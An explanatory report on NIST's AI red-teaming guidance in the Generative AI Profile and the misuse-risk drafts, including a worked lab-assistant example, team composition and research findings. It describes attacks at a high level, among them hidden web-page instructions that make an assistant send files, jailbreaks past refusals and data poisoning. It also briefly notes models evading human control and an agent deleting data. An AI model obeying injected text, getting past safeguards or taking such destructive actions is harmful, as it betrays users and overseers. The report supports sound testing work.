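# NIST guidance on AI red teaming in the Generative AI Profile and the misuse-risk drafts

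## The two documents and where they came from

AI red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs attack an AI system to find its flaws and vulnerabilities. A red team might try to coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent, or plant instructions in a web page to see whether they change the behaviour of a system that reads it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has published advice on this testing in two documents. The first is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024), usually called the Profile, which is final. The second is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024), which NIST has published only in draft, first in July 2024 and again in January 2025.

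NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce and develops measurements, tools and technical standards. Both documents are voluntary guidelines, and NIST does not inspect companies for compliance or fine them for ignoring the advice. Such guidelines can still matter because they give developers, customers and lawmakers a shared list of careful practices, and because binding rules can refer to them, as the White House planned for NIST's advice on red teaming.

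### The Risk Management Framework

Both documents build on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to the risks of AI in general that NIST released in January 2023. Risk in the framework combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. The framework divides the work of handling risk into four functions:

- Govern covers an organisation's policies, roles and culture, including who answers for AI risk and how much of it the organisation will tolerate.
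- Map covers the setting: what the system is for, who will use it, what could go wrong and how badly.
- Measure covers testing and evaluation.
- Manage covers the response, which can mean reducing a risk, transferring it, avoiding it or accepting it.

A hospital might want a generative AI system to summarise patient records. Under Govern, it decides who can approve the system and what error rate is too high. Under Map, it notes that a false summary could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Under Measure, it has clinicians check summaries against the records and try to provoke mistakes. Under Manage, it fixes the system, restricts it or drops it. The framework has no fixed pass mark, so the hospital sets its own tolerance for risk, within the law.

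### What Executive Order 14110 asked for

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies instructions on AI. Section 4.1(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to complete several tasks (Federal Register, 2023). NIST produced the two documents in response to two of those tasks.

Section 4.1(a)(i)(A) called for a companion to the Risk Management Framework for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio, video or other content. That task led to the Profile. Section 4.1(a)(ii) called for guidelines and procedures to let developers, "especially of dual-use foundation models", conduct red-teaming tests. It also called for guidelines on assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of those models. NIST AI 800-1 cites this section as its basis.

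The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data itself, without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and is useful across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform very well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with these abilities meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to keep users from them. A red team that attacks the safeguards is testing how well they do this.

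Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing such models to report to the government, including on how each model performed in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". Until that guidance existed, companies were to report whatever red teaming they had done on listed dangers, including biological weapons and software vulnerabilities. The guidance would be voluntary, but companies would have had to report results from tests based on it. The requirement ended when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a date recorded in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, a copy of part of the US Code.

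### From the request for information to the second draft

NIST (2023) began by inviting comments on its tasks under the order, in a notice of 21 December 2023 with a deadline of 2 February 2024. The notice treated the generative AI companion and the red-teaming guidelines as separate assignments and listed twelve topics for the guidelines. These included the best mix of backgrounds and skills on a red team, the records an exercise should produce, the limits of the method, and whether small organisations could afford it. NIST also asked whether a red team should test a model, a whole system or a particular deployment.

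A draft of the Profile followed in April 2024. The final version came out on 26 July 2024, 270 days after the order. The law firm Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) lists it as one of five releases that day. Three were final versions of drafts NIST had issued earlier that year. The other two were new: the first draft of NIST AI 800-1, open for comment until 9 September, and Dioptra, free software for testing how AI systems hold up under attack.

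On its web page about the order's testing tasks, NIST presented the first draft as its response to the red-teaming assignment, alongside Dioptra and two evaluation programmes. The draft fits that assignment only loosely, because Biden had asked for procedures for red-teaming tests and the draft is a guide to managing misuse risk from before a model exists until after its release. Only one of its 21 recommended practices, Practice 4.2, is mainly about red teaming an AI model. The advice on red teaming is not a step-by-step manual but about a page of condensed recommendations that depend on the surrounding practices.

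The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), came out on 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation. According to NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society had commented on the first draft. The new version had an appendix on measurement methods, and two more that apply the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse and to cyber misuse. It also had more guidance for developers who release their models openly. A small edit changed "guidelines" to "voluntary guidelines" in the opening sentence. The comment period ran until 15 March 2025.

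### How to read the Profile

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory produced the Profile with a public working group on generative AI that met online. The Profile lists eight NIST staff members and guest researchers as authors (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024). The working group limited itself to four subjects: governance, testing before deployment, tracing where content comes from, and disclosing incidents. As a result, many of the Profile's recommendations concern watermarks and the origin of content, and whole parts of the Risk Management Framework have no entry.

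A NIST "profile" applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. This one is for any organisation that designs, develops or uses generative AI, from a company training a large model to an office that has bought a chatbot. NIST warns that not every recommendation applies to every reader.

It opens with twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

1. Information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
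2. Confabulation, NIST's word for false content that a system presents with confidence (the common term is "hallucination").
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content.
4. Loss of data privacy.
5. Environmental impacts.
6. Harmful bias, and outputs that are too uniform.
7. Human-AI configuration, which covers poor interactions between people and systems, such as relying on the system too much.
8. Damage to information integrity, including large-scale disinformation.
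9. Information security, both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI.
10. Intellectual property violations.
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content.
12. Value chain risks, from outside components that nobody has properly checked.

NIST limited the list to risks for which evidence already existed and left out speculative ones that more advanced systems might bring. The listed risks still vary widely, so the Profile has to cover red teams that need different people and different tests, such as one looking for weapons knowledge and one looking for stereotypes.

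The tables come after the risks and contain 212 suggested actions. Each action has a code, such as MS-1.3-003 for the third action under Measure 1.3. The letters stand for a function of the framework (GV for Govern, MP for Map, MS for Measure, MG for Manage), the middle number is a subcategory of that function, and the last number is the action's place in the list. A heading above each group of actions gives the subcategory's intended outcome. For Measure 1.3, the intended outcome is that independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, take part in regular assessments.

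The action is to verify that the people who conduct "structured human feedback exercises" are not directly involved in developing the same model. It is tagged with the risks it addresses, human-AI configuration and data privacy. A line below the group lists the kinds of work it may be relevant to, including AI development, AI deployment and testing.

MS-1.3-003 does not mention red teaming. It applies to red teams only because the preceding action, MS-1.3-002, lists red teaming among the exercises that MS-1.3-003 covers. Such indirect references are typical of the tables. Eleven of the 212 actions mention red teaming or red teamers by name, seven of them under Measure, and others cover it through broader terms such as "adversarial testing". The actions are also short, and MS-1.3-003 does not specify who should do the verifying or whether a colleague from the next team is independent enough.

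Some of the missing explanation is in Appendix A, which has a section on testing before deployment. NIST warns there that current tests may not match the conditions in which people will use a system. It presents red teaming as one of three ways to gather "structured public feedback", alongside field tests and participatory engagement (such as focus groups and surveys). The appendix also has the Profile's fullest account of who might make up a red team.

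### How to read NIST AI 800-1

NIST AI 800-1 came from a different part of the agency, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which NIST had set up to carry on the work the order began. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. US AISI wrote the guidance mainly for the initial developers of dual-use foundation models, because they know most about how a model works and control how others first get access to it. The second draft is still mainly for developers, but it also has suggestions for other groups, including cloud companies, app stores, outside evaluators and the public.

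The misuse-risk drafts cover a narrower subject than the Profile. Misuse risk is the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm, again as a combination of probability and severity. Accidents, bias and hallucination are outside the scope. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute refers readers to the Profile and other guidance for bias and hallucination.

Developers should estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. If a model only repeats dangerous instructions that any search engine will find, its marginal risk is small. The Profile gives an example of the same reasoning, citing studies in which the language models of the time gave people planning a biological attack little help beyond what a web search offered. The comparison has to be repeated for stronger models, and the Profile recommends continued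 assessment.

The guidance has seven objectives, which US AISI reworded between the drafts:

| | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anticipate potential misuse risk | Identify potential misuse risk |
| 2 | Establish plans for managing misuse risk | Plan to manage misuse risk |
| 3 | Manage the risks of model theft | Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) |
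| 4 | Measure misuse risk | Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments |
| 5 | Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deploying foundation models | Mitigate misuse risk before deployments |
| 6 | Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment | Monitor and respond to misuse |
| 7 | Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk | Disclose misuse risk management practices |

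Each objective is an outcome to aim for, and the practices listed under it are suggested ways to achieve it. Each practice comes with recommendations for doing it well and a list of documentation that a developer could keep to show it has done so. A developer may choose a different practice, in which case US AISI suggests keeping similar records and explaining why the alternative works at least as well.

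Practice 4.2 of the second draft, "Red-team safeguards", shows how the layers fit together. It belongs to Objective 4, on measurement, and has nine recommendations. The practice is to use red teaming to find out whether threat actors, the people or groups who might misuse the model, could get past its safeguards. Safeguards are measures that prevent misuse, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. The first recommendation is to test whether a red team with adequate resources can misuse the model in a realistic setting, either by reaching a goal set beforehand or by completing a related proxy task, a safe substitute for a dangerous one. For example, a team might try to extract instructions for a harmless procedure that the developer has told the model to treat as forbidden.

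Some recommendations are firmer than others. "Provide the red team with a clearly defined task" is a plain instruction, but developers need only "consider" testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product. The documentation list consists of a description of each exercise (including its goal and the team's expertise, time and access to the model) and a high-level summary of the results.

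To carry out Practice 4.2, a developer needs the threat actors from Practice 1.2, which has the developer describe who might misuse the model, for what purpose and by what steps. The developer then uses the results of Practice 4.2 in Objective 5. There, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to have evidence that safeguards work before relying on them, and then to judge the residual risk, which is the misuse risk that remains with the safeguards in place. If that risk is too high to manage, the developer decides whether to change or delay the release.

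## What red teaming means in each document and what it should test

In the Profile, NIST defines AI red teaming as a structured exercise for finding flaws in an AI system, "such as inaccurate, harmful, or discriminatory outputs". Practice 4.2 of the second draft uses it more narrowly, to find out whether threat actors could get past the safeguards against misuse. If a chatbot invents drug doses, a red team working from the Profile should report it, but a team working from Practice 4.2 could omit it because nobody is misusing the model.

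Suppose a developer trains a large general-purpose model, and a laboratory supply company builds it into a research assistant. The assistant answers scientists' questions, searches their files and orders materials for them. How each company should red-team the assistant depends on which document it follows and how much of the system it controls.

### Two uses of one term

The Profile treats red teaming as one form of public feedback. NIST wants to use this feedback to find out whether a system works as intended and to check the results of more traditional measurements. For the lab assistant, biologists in a focus group could say what worries them, a field test could follow fifty scientists using it for a month, and a red team would try to make it fail.

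Field tests with many users can estimate how often a problem will arise in ordinary use, but a red team usually cannot, because its members are deliberately looking for failures. If they get the assistant to recommend a dangerous mixture of solvents on the fortieth attempt, the supplier learns that the failure is possible but not how many scientists will encounter it. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on measuring AI's real-world effects, suggests using both methods, so that field tests can show whether the weaknesses the red team found also occur in ordinary use.

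The two uses of the term overlap. A longer description in the Profile's appendix says that red teaming can also show how bad behaviour could occur and "stress test safeguards", so Practice 4.2 covers one of the Profile's purposes for red teaming.

In the second draft's glossary, the U.S. AI Safety Institute keeps the broad definition of red teaming from Executive Order 14110, which covers discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and a system's limitations as well as misuse, but Practice 4.2 deals only with misuse. A developer who read only the glossary could test the lab assistant for sexist job advertisements and believe it had carried out the practice. When a company says it has red-teamed a model according to NIST's guidance, it is useful to ask which suggested action or practice it followed.

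### How red teaming differs from other tests

A capability evaluation, the subject of Practice 4.1, measures what a model can do when evaluators try hard to get its best performance. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises them to improve the prompts, add software tools or train the model further before scoring it. For the lab assistant, the developer might test whether the underlying model can help a beginner fix a failed laboratory procedure. An expert could pose as a malicious user and grade the answers. A more expensive option is an uplift study, in which people attempt a task with the model's help and researchers measure how much better they do than they would without it.

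Practice 4.2 is about whether an attacker could get past the safeguards and use those abilities. A developer needs both results to judge the risk, because how much a broken safeguard exposes depends on how much useful information the model has about dangerous procedures. US AISI suggests starting with tests that take few resources and might show the model lacks a dangerous ability, then moving to more precise, resource-intensive ones if the first results are worrying or unclear.

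The second draft separates unauthorised access to a model from unauthorised use of it. A thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) from the developer's servers has gained unauthorised access. A customer who is allowed to use the lab assistant but tricks it into giving forbidden instructions is an example of unauthorised use. Practice 3.1, which is about model theft, suggests penetration tests and cybersecurity red teams, while Practice 4.2 covers tricking the model. Both practices use the phrase "red team", so a developer could hire a cybersecurity red team, get a good result and still know nothing about how easily customers can get around the model's refusals.

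Security specialists sometimes distinguish red teaming from penetration testing. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites a usage in which a red team models an adversary and maps possible weaknesses, while penetration testers actively try to find them. Practice 4.2 combines the two, since the developer first describes the threat actors and then has a team attack as those actors might.

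A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers. For example, the supplier might ask every new version of the lab assistant the same 500 chemistry questions and compare the scores. NIST recommends benchmarks for bias, such as Winogender Schemas, a set of paired sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. Fixed questions make comparison easy, but both documents warn that they may have been in the model's training data. A red team can change its approach after every answer, so its work is harder to repeat but closer to what an attacker would do.

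### What the Profile's red teams should attack

The Profile recommends red teaming in four of its suggested actions and specifies what to look for. The examples in the last column apply these actions to the lab assistant.

| Action | What the red team looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| MS-2.7-007, security | Use of the system to attack others, and attacks on the system itself, such as prompt injection and data poisoning | Hidden text on a web page tells the assistant to send a scientist's files to a stranger |
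| MS-2.10-001, privacy | Leaks of training data and of personal, confidential or copyrighted information, including people's locations | A user gets the assistant to repeat another laboratory's unpublished results |
| MS-2.11-002, bias | Unequal treatment, using prompts that change one detail or give very little context | The assistant rates the same CV lower when the name on it changes |
| MP-5.1-005, unforeseen failures | "Anomalous or unforeseen failure modes" | The stock database fails in the middle of an order and the assistant buys the same chemical forty times |

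The security action covers much more than conversation with a chatbot. NIST lists data poisoning, which means tampering with the material a model learns from, and membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. It also lists sponge examples, which are inputs designed to use as much computing power as possible. A red team needs people with a machine learning background to test for these attacks, which a group of chemists would probably miss.

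For bias, the Profile recommends red teaming as one way to "quantify harms". A single shocking answer can't do that, so the team would have to run matched prompts many times with different names and count the differences, which would make the exercise much like a benchmark. MP-5.1-005 addresses unforeseen failures. Nobody can list these in advance, so nobody can say when the team has looked hard enough. The action also allows role-playing exercises or chaos testing (deliberately disrupting parts of a system) in place of red teaming.

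None of the four actions mentions weapons. The Profile's closest match to Practice 4.2 is MS-2.6-007, which recommends regular checks on whether people could get around a system's safety measures and is tagged for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The action does not use the term "red teaming", so an organisation searching the Profile for that term would miss the action most relevant to a malicious user of the lab assistant.

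NIST leaves the choice among these targets to the organisation. MS-1.1-008 calls for defining the uses and possible harms for which red teaming would help most, and MP-5.1-004 calls for setting priorities by estimated risk. NIST also warns that jailbreaking tests, which try to get past a system's restrictions, may not systematically assess whether the system is valid and reliable. For example, the lab assistant could resist every attack and still give scientists wrong answers to ordinary questions.

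### From the bare model to the finished product

A developer learns something different at each of the three levels of testing in Practice 4.2: the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a product. (How much access the attacker has to the model is a separate matter.)

Red teaming a model with its safeguards off shows what an attacker could get if every protection failed. If skilled people cannot misuse the model in this state, the developer has less reason to worry about the safeguards. Repeating the test with the safeguards on shows how much difference they make; if the team succeeds just as often, the safeguards are doing very little.

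The product can also behave differently from the model, in ways that a test of the model alone would not reveal. The developer's model may refuse a dangerous request typed by a user, yet follow the same request when it appears in a file the lab assistant searches. The supplier's own controls could also reduce the risk, for instance by letting the assistant order hazardous materials only for approved accounts.

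When NIST invited comments in December 2023, OpenAI, Mozilla and the Consumer Technology Association had all asked it to separate red teaming of models from red teaming of systems, according to Feffer and colleagues' analysis of the responses. OpenAI wrote that it tested ChatGPT again when the interface changed, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

US AISI's advice merely to consider these levels is weak, given how much they can change the result. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the field focuses too much on how models behave and too little on how they work inside applications and affect the people around them. Testing the finished product addresses how models work inside applications, but it would not reveal, as a field test might, that scientists had stopped checking the assistant's orders because it was usually right.

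### Deliberate misuse and marginal risk

The second draft covers only deliberate misuse, which makes a red team's job clearer. The team has an adversary to imitate and a goal to reach, so everyone can agree afterwards on whether it succeeded.

Only marginal risk counts under the draft, so a broken safeguard is not always serious. A red team that gets the lab assistant to explain a textbook reaction has shown almost nothing about the danger. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to consider whether a model would make an attack cheaper, more effective or possible on a larger scale, and what obstacles the attacker would still face. Many attacks depend on several tasks in sequence, including physical ones, and a model may help with only some of them. The right baseline is still in dispute, especially for models that anyone can download.

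The chain from model output to harm is much shorter for some of the other misuses in the draft. A sexual image of a real person made without their consent is itself harmful, so a red team that gets a model to produce one has shown more about the final harm than a team that extracts one step of a weapons procedure.

### Cases at the edge of the scope

The first hard case involves an agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. A scientist asks the AI lab assistant to free up storage space, and it deletes the only copy of a year's results. This case falls outside Practice 4.2 because nobody meant any harm, so a red team has no threat actor to imitate. Practice 4.2 would cover the same loss if the assistant had deleted the files because of an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page.

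The definition of a dual-use foundation model lists evading human control among the dangerous abilities. A model could therefore come under the guidance because it can evade control, yet the tests would not cover damage it did with nobody directing it. In Appendix D of the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute says that organisations may also consider unintentional harm from researchers who lack safety expertise. This covers carelessness by people working with chemical or biological agents, but not software that goes wrong by itself.

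The Profile is more useful here because it includes unforeseen failures among the things a red team should find. It also suggests making sure that an organisation can deactivate a system when necessary. But its suggested actions mention autonomous agents only once, in a long list of security concerns, and do not explain how to test what an agent does over a long task with real permissions. The supplier would have to design that test itself, perhaps by giving the assistant a copy of the file system and a series of vague instructions.

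If the supplier fine-tunes the developer's model on its own laboratory procedures, the developer's red-team results will describe a model that the supplier no longer uses. US AISI warns that fine-tuning can make a model refuse dangerous requests less often. The Profile more directly advises verifying that fine-tuning has not damaged the safety and security controls (MS-2.7-008) and reassessing the risks afterwards (MG-3.1-003). It also recommends re-evaluating a fine-tuned model's safety features when the model's risk exceeds the organisation's tolerance (MS-2.6-003), but the organisation may need the re-evaluation to find out whether it does.

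The supplier may also be able to use the model only by sending requests to the developer's servers. It can then red-team its own product, but it cannot turn off the model's safeguards or inspect the training data. For what the supplier cannot test itself, NIST suggests reading the developer's system cards and model cards (published descriptions of a system and its testing) and writing a right to evaluate the developer's processes into the contract. A small supplier may not have the bargaining power to get that right.

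The second draft tells companies in this position to start from what the developer shares, then review all seven objectives if necessary, with particular attention to Objectives 5 and 6, on mitigation and monitoring. Emphasizing those two over red teaming, which falls under Objective 4, is hard to justify for the lab assistant, because the supplier built the file search and the ordering system and the developer may never have tested them.

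### Whether the term is too loose for policy

Feffer and colleagues doubt that the term "red teaming" is specific enough to base rules on. They examined six exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. The exercises differed in their purpose, what the team tested, who took part, what resources they had, and what happened to the findings.

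The papers varied just as much. In 20 of them, people attacked models by hand. In 42, they had help from AI, such as in writing the attacks. Another 14 used programs that kept changing a prompt until it worked, and 28 targeted a particular part of a system or its training. 69 papers dealt only with risks that people judge differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with risks that the paper reviewing them treats as unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data. That division is debatable, since it puts instructions for building a bomb among the disputed risks. Still, two companies could both truthfully report that they had red-teamed a model even if their tests had almost nothing in common.

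The executive order's definition of red teaming leaves open which risks the method suits, who should take part, what resources they need and whether red teaming is enough without other tests. Feffer and colleagues conclude that using red teaming to answer every safety concern "verges on security theater", meaning that it reassures regulators without solving the problem. Participants given a broad assignment may still search narrowly. In one exercise, some participants with limited time kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful answers were easy to get there.

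They acknowledge that they could see only what companies had made public, and private testing may be better organised. They also found that in all six cases red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object to the vague use of the term, and at least one large developer, Google, shared that complaint. It told NIST that people often use "red-teaming" as a "catch-all" for safety testing, which it called "confusing and potentially counter-productive".

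Practice 4.2 addresses much of the criticism. Feffer and colleagues propose questions for planning an exercise, such as which version of the model is being tested, what the threat is, what would count as success and what resources the team has. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends a defined task, a measure of success and a comparison between the red team and a real threat actor. A rule requiring this kind of exercise would be much harder to satisfy with brief, casual prompting. The criticism applies more to the Profile, because several of its actions mention red teaming without giving a goal or a way to judge the result.

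Another reply, made in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), is that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming and should borrow its more mature methods. The paper acknowledges a gap between the two groups, since no cyber red team in the literature it reviewed had exploited an AI component. The argument is convincing for the hidden instructions that steal a scientist's files, but less so for the biased rating of a CV, where there is no intruder and people may disagree about what counts as a failure.

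According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), AI red teaming "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation", but existing practice suggests that its main objective is coverage, a full view of the ways a system could do harm. Coverage is a reasonable aim for the Profile, but it fits poorly with Practice 4.2, where a team has one defined goal and little reason to look beyond it.

Practitioners still disagreed in 2025 about what red teaming means. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), people at firms that test other companies' systems described it as a simulated attack to detect technical risks, while a risk management expert described it as testing in advance to keep an AI system from producing harmful content. It is safest for lawmakers and customers to specify the exercise they want rather than rely on the name. The reporting rule in Executive Order 14110 would have had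 this problem, because it referred to red-team tests based on NIST's guidance and the two documents lead to different tests.

### How the Profile's view of the risks has aged

An organisation's choice of tests also depends on which dangers it considers real. The Profile's account of the dangers dates from July 2024, when it judged that language models added little to biological threats. NIST also noted that making and using a biological weapon takes expertise, materials and equipment, so AI's effect would depend on which of these obstacles mattered most and whether a model could help with them.

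The position changed within a year. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Neither decision proves that a chatbot can produce a biological weapon, but after them a developer can no longer cite the Profile as a reason to leave biology out of a red team's assignment.

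The Profile was less reassuring about cyberattacks from the start. NIST wrote that language models could reportedly already find some software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. It also expected to revise the document as evidence of further risks appeared. Until it does, the suggested actions are a better guide than the risk descriptions, because any judgement about how much a model helps attackers depends on how capable the model is. The advice to keep checking whether people can get around a system's safety measures applies to all models.

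## Who should be on a red team

To test the lab assistant for every failure described so far, a red team would need several kinds of people. A chemist can recognise a dangerous mixture of solvents, and a machine learning engineer can test for data poisoning. A technician at a customer's laboratory in Seoul knows how staff there phrase their requests and which shortcuts they take. A scientist who has lost jobs because of her name may notice bias in a CV rating that her colleagues miss.

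NIST recommends diversity in both documents but doesn't distinguish between demographic background, professional discipline, subject expertise, and knowledge of the place where people will use the system. A team can easily have one of these and lack the others. For example, five software engineers from five countries may know no chemistry, and adding chemists might not give the team anyone who knows how a hospital laboratory works.

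### What the Profile recommends

NIST's broadest statement on red team membership is in Appendix A, where it writes that "demographically and interdisciplinarily diverse" teams can find flaws in the varied settings where people will use a system. It adds that teams should have "domain expertise, and awareness of socio-cultural aspects within the deployment context".

Four suggested actions give more detail:

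- MP-1.2-001 calls for interdisciplinary teams to measure and manage risk. It lists eight attributes for them, including "demographic groups", "lived experiences" and "professions", and does not rank them.
- MP-1.2-002 is about resemblance to the users. People who take part in public feedback exercises should be "representative of diverse in-context user populations". For the lab assistant that means scientists and technicians, so a random sample of the public would not do.
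- MS-1.3-001 calls for defining the "relevant groups of interest" while planning an exercise. Its examples are demographic groups, subject matter experts and people with experience of generative AI.
- MS-1.3-002 recommends consulting people with "expertise and familiarity in the context of use", "and/or" people who represent the populations concerned.

The "and/or" lets a company follow MS-1.3-002 with experts alone or with ordinary users alone. MS-1.3-001 is the most useful of the four because it makes the organisation decide whom it needs before recruiting. All this advice is still in the Profile, although the Trump administration told NIST in 2025 to remove language about diversity from the Risk Management Framework.

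Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) summarises a workshop the university hosted that February, where academic and industry experts met to advise NIST as it prepared its guidance. Hoda Heidari, a professor there, said that the teams in six industry exercises had ranged from subject experts to random samples of community members to language models. She proposed that organisations specify their criteria for including or excluding people, the reasons for those criteria, the number of internal and external members, and the spread of expertise. The second draft of NIST AI 800-1 has developers document a team's composition and expertise, but not the reasons for choosing it. Without the reasons, a reader cannot tell whether a team of eight chemists was chosen deliberately or because those people were available.

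### Four types of exercise

Appendix A describes four types of red-teaming exercise, which differ in who takes part.

| Type | Who takes part | When it is useful, according to NIST |
|---|---|---|
| General public | People likely to use the system or encounter its outputs, who need not be experts | When testers' own experiences matter; it can work better with large groups |
| Expert | Specialists in a field such as medicine, biotechnology or cybersecurity | When the test needs knowledge of that field |
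| Combination | Specialists and members of the public | When enough specialists are hard to find; it may also cover more of the possible attacks |
| Human with AI | Generative AI working with specialists or non-specialists | When cost matters; people and AI may also be suited to finding different harms |

NIST suggests that experts in a combination exercise could "modify or verify" prompts that members of the public have written. Suppose a technician asks the lab assistant which leftover solvents can go into the same waste bottle, and the answer looks sensible. A chemist could check whether the question touches on a real danger, then rewrite it to name two solvents that react violently. The new prompt would still be based on a question people really ask, but it would test a case where a wrong answer could hurt someone. Government exercises have since combined public and expert testers.

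Specialists from different fields can also work on the same team. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) describes a workshop where each team of three to five people included both clinicians and technical people. They looked for failures that would affect well-intentioned users, such as a harmful answer to a doctor's honest question. A team made up only of security specialists would struggle to recognise many of these failures.

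### Skill and diversity in the misuse-risk drafts

In the first draft of NIST AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to choose red teams for their ability to achieve the exercise's goal and to rely on outside experts. Practice 4.2 did not mention diversity. The second draft keeps ability to succeed at the task as the main criterion but lists "diversity of perspectives" among the factors to consider, along with expertise, independence and the absence of conflicting incentives.

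"Perspectives" is a looser term than the Profile's "demographic groups", so two chemists with different training could qualify. Diversity also has a different purpose here, because the team is imitating an attacker and does not have to resemble the system's users. A developer would add someone who might try an attack the others would not think of.

Skill arguably matters much more than diversity when a red team is testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A representative sample of the public could test a chatbot for a month and still not know whether its advice on growing a pathogen was any good. Few people can judge this, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that developers may have no access to them, partly because the relevant information is often secret.

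The objection is right about who should judge the answers but less convincing about who should attack. A main fear about these models is that they will help non-experts, and an expert may find it hard to ask questions as a beginner would. The languages a team uses also matter. *Going PLACES* (2026), a paper on red teaming image generators in the Global South, notes that prompts mixing two languages can get past safeguards that developers have tuned for standard ones. A team that attacks only in English could miss that weakness, even if its members know a lot of biology.

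### Whether diverse teams find more

The argument for a diverse red team is that people with different backgrounds notice different failures, and that some of the failures a uniform team would miss are serious enough to justify the effort of recruiting a varied one.

Good evidence shows that people notice different things, and most of it comes from studies in which they rate the same material. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the targeted group with ratings from outsiders and found significant differences. Outsiders rated content about Asians as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but they rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than insiders did. A team of outsiders could therefore overlook some harms and exaggerate others.

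Studies differ on which traits affect people's judgments of harm. In *PluriHarms* (2026), education, gender, political affiliation and experience of online toxicity predicted how harmful people found a prompt. Ethnicity, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion did not, at least on their own. But *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes a set of 107,620 comments for which religious leaning, age and sexuality had the most significant effects. No standard list of demographic categories will suit every exercise, which is another reason to choose the groups during planning, as MS-1.3-001 recommends.

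Harm ratings can depend more on the question asked than on who answers it. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), annotators scored AI-generated images for harm to themselves and harm to others. White annotators' scores averaged 0.70 for harm to themselves and 1.04 for harm to others, and Latinx annotators' averaged 0.81 and 1.20. The gap between the two questions was more than twice as large as the gap between the two groups.

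There is less evidence that a team's make-up changes which failures it can provoke. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), 20 students and graduates of South Korea's regional universities each had 45 minutes to make a chatbot produce the common stereotype that they are inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in Seoul. They made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded, 14 were ambiguous and 16 failed.

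Many participants drew on their own experiences. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities, and got a chatbot to play a parent who disparages a tutor after an interview. Kim and colleagues also cite a healthcare exercise in which medical professionals found critical risks that technical teams had missed. But their study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that graduates of Seoul's universities would have found less.

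*STAR* (2024) included such a comparison. Members of a demographic group carried out half of the attacks aimed at that group, and outsiders carried out the other half. The result Kim and colleagues cite from it is again about judgement. Members of the targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did.

It is easier to show that the choice of attacker matters when the attackers are programs. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024), researchers ranked four chatbots by how fairly they treated women, using 1,000 attacks from each of seven language models. The ranking depended heavily on which model had written the attacks, so a company could make its chatbot look fairer than a rival's by picking a red team that favored it.

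Heidari warned at the Carnegie Mellon workshop that instructions could also influence what testers look for, and she later helped to test the idea. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five real exercises, rewrote them to target different harms, and gave them all to the same attacking model, which made 22,500 attacks on five other models or versions of itself. Changing the kind of harm in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% of the time when they didn't, though other features of those instructions may explain part of the difference.

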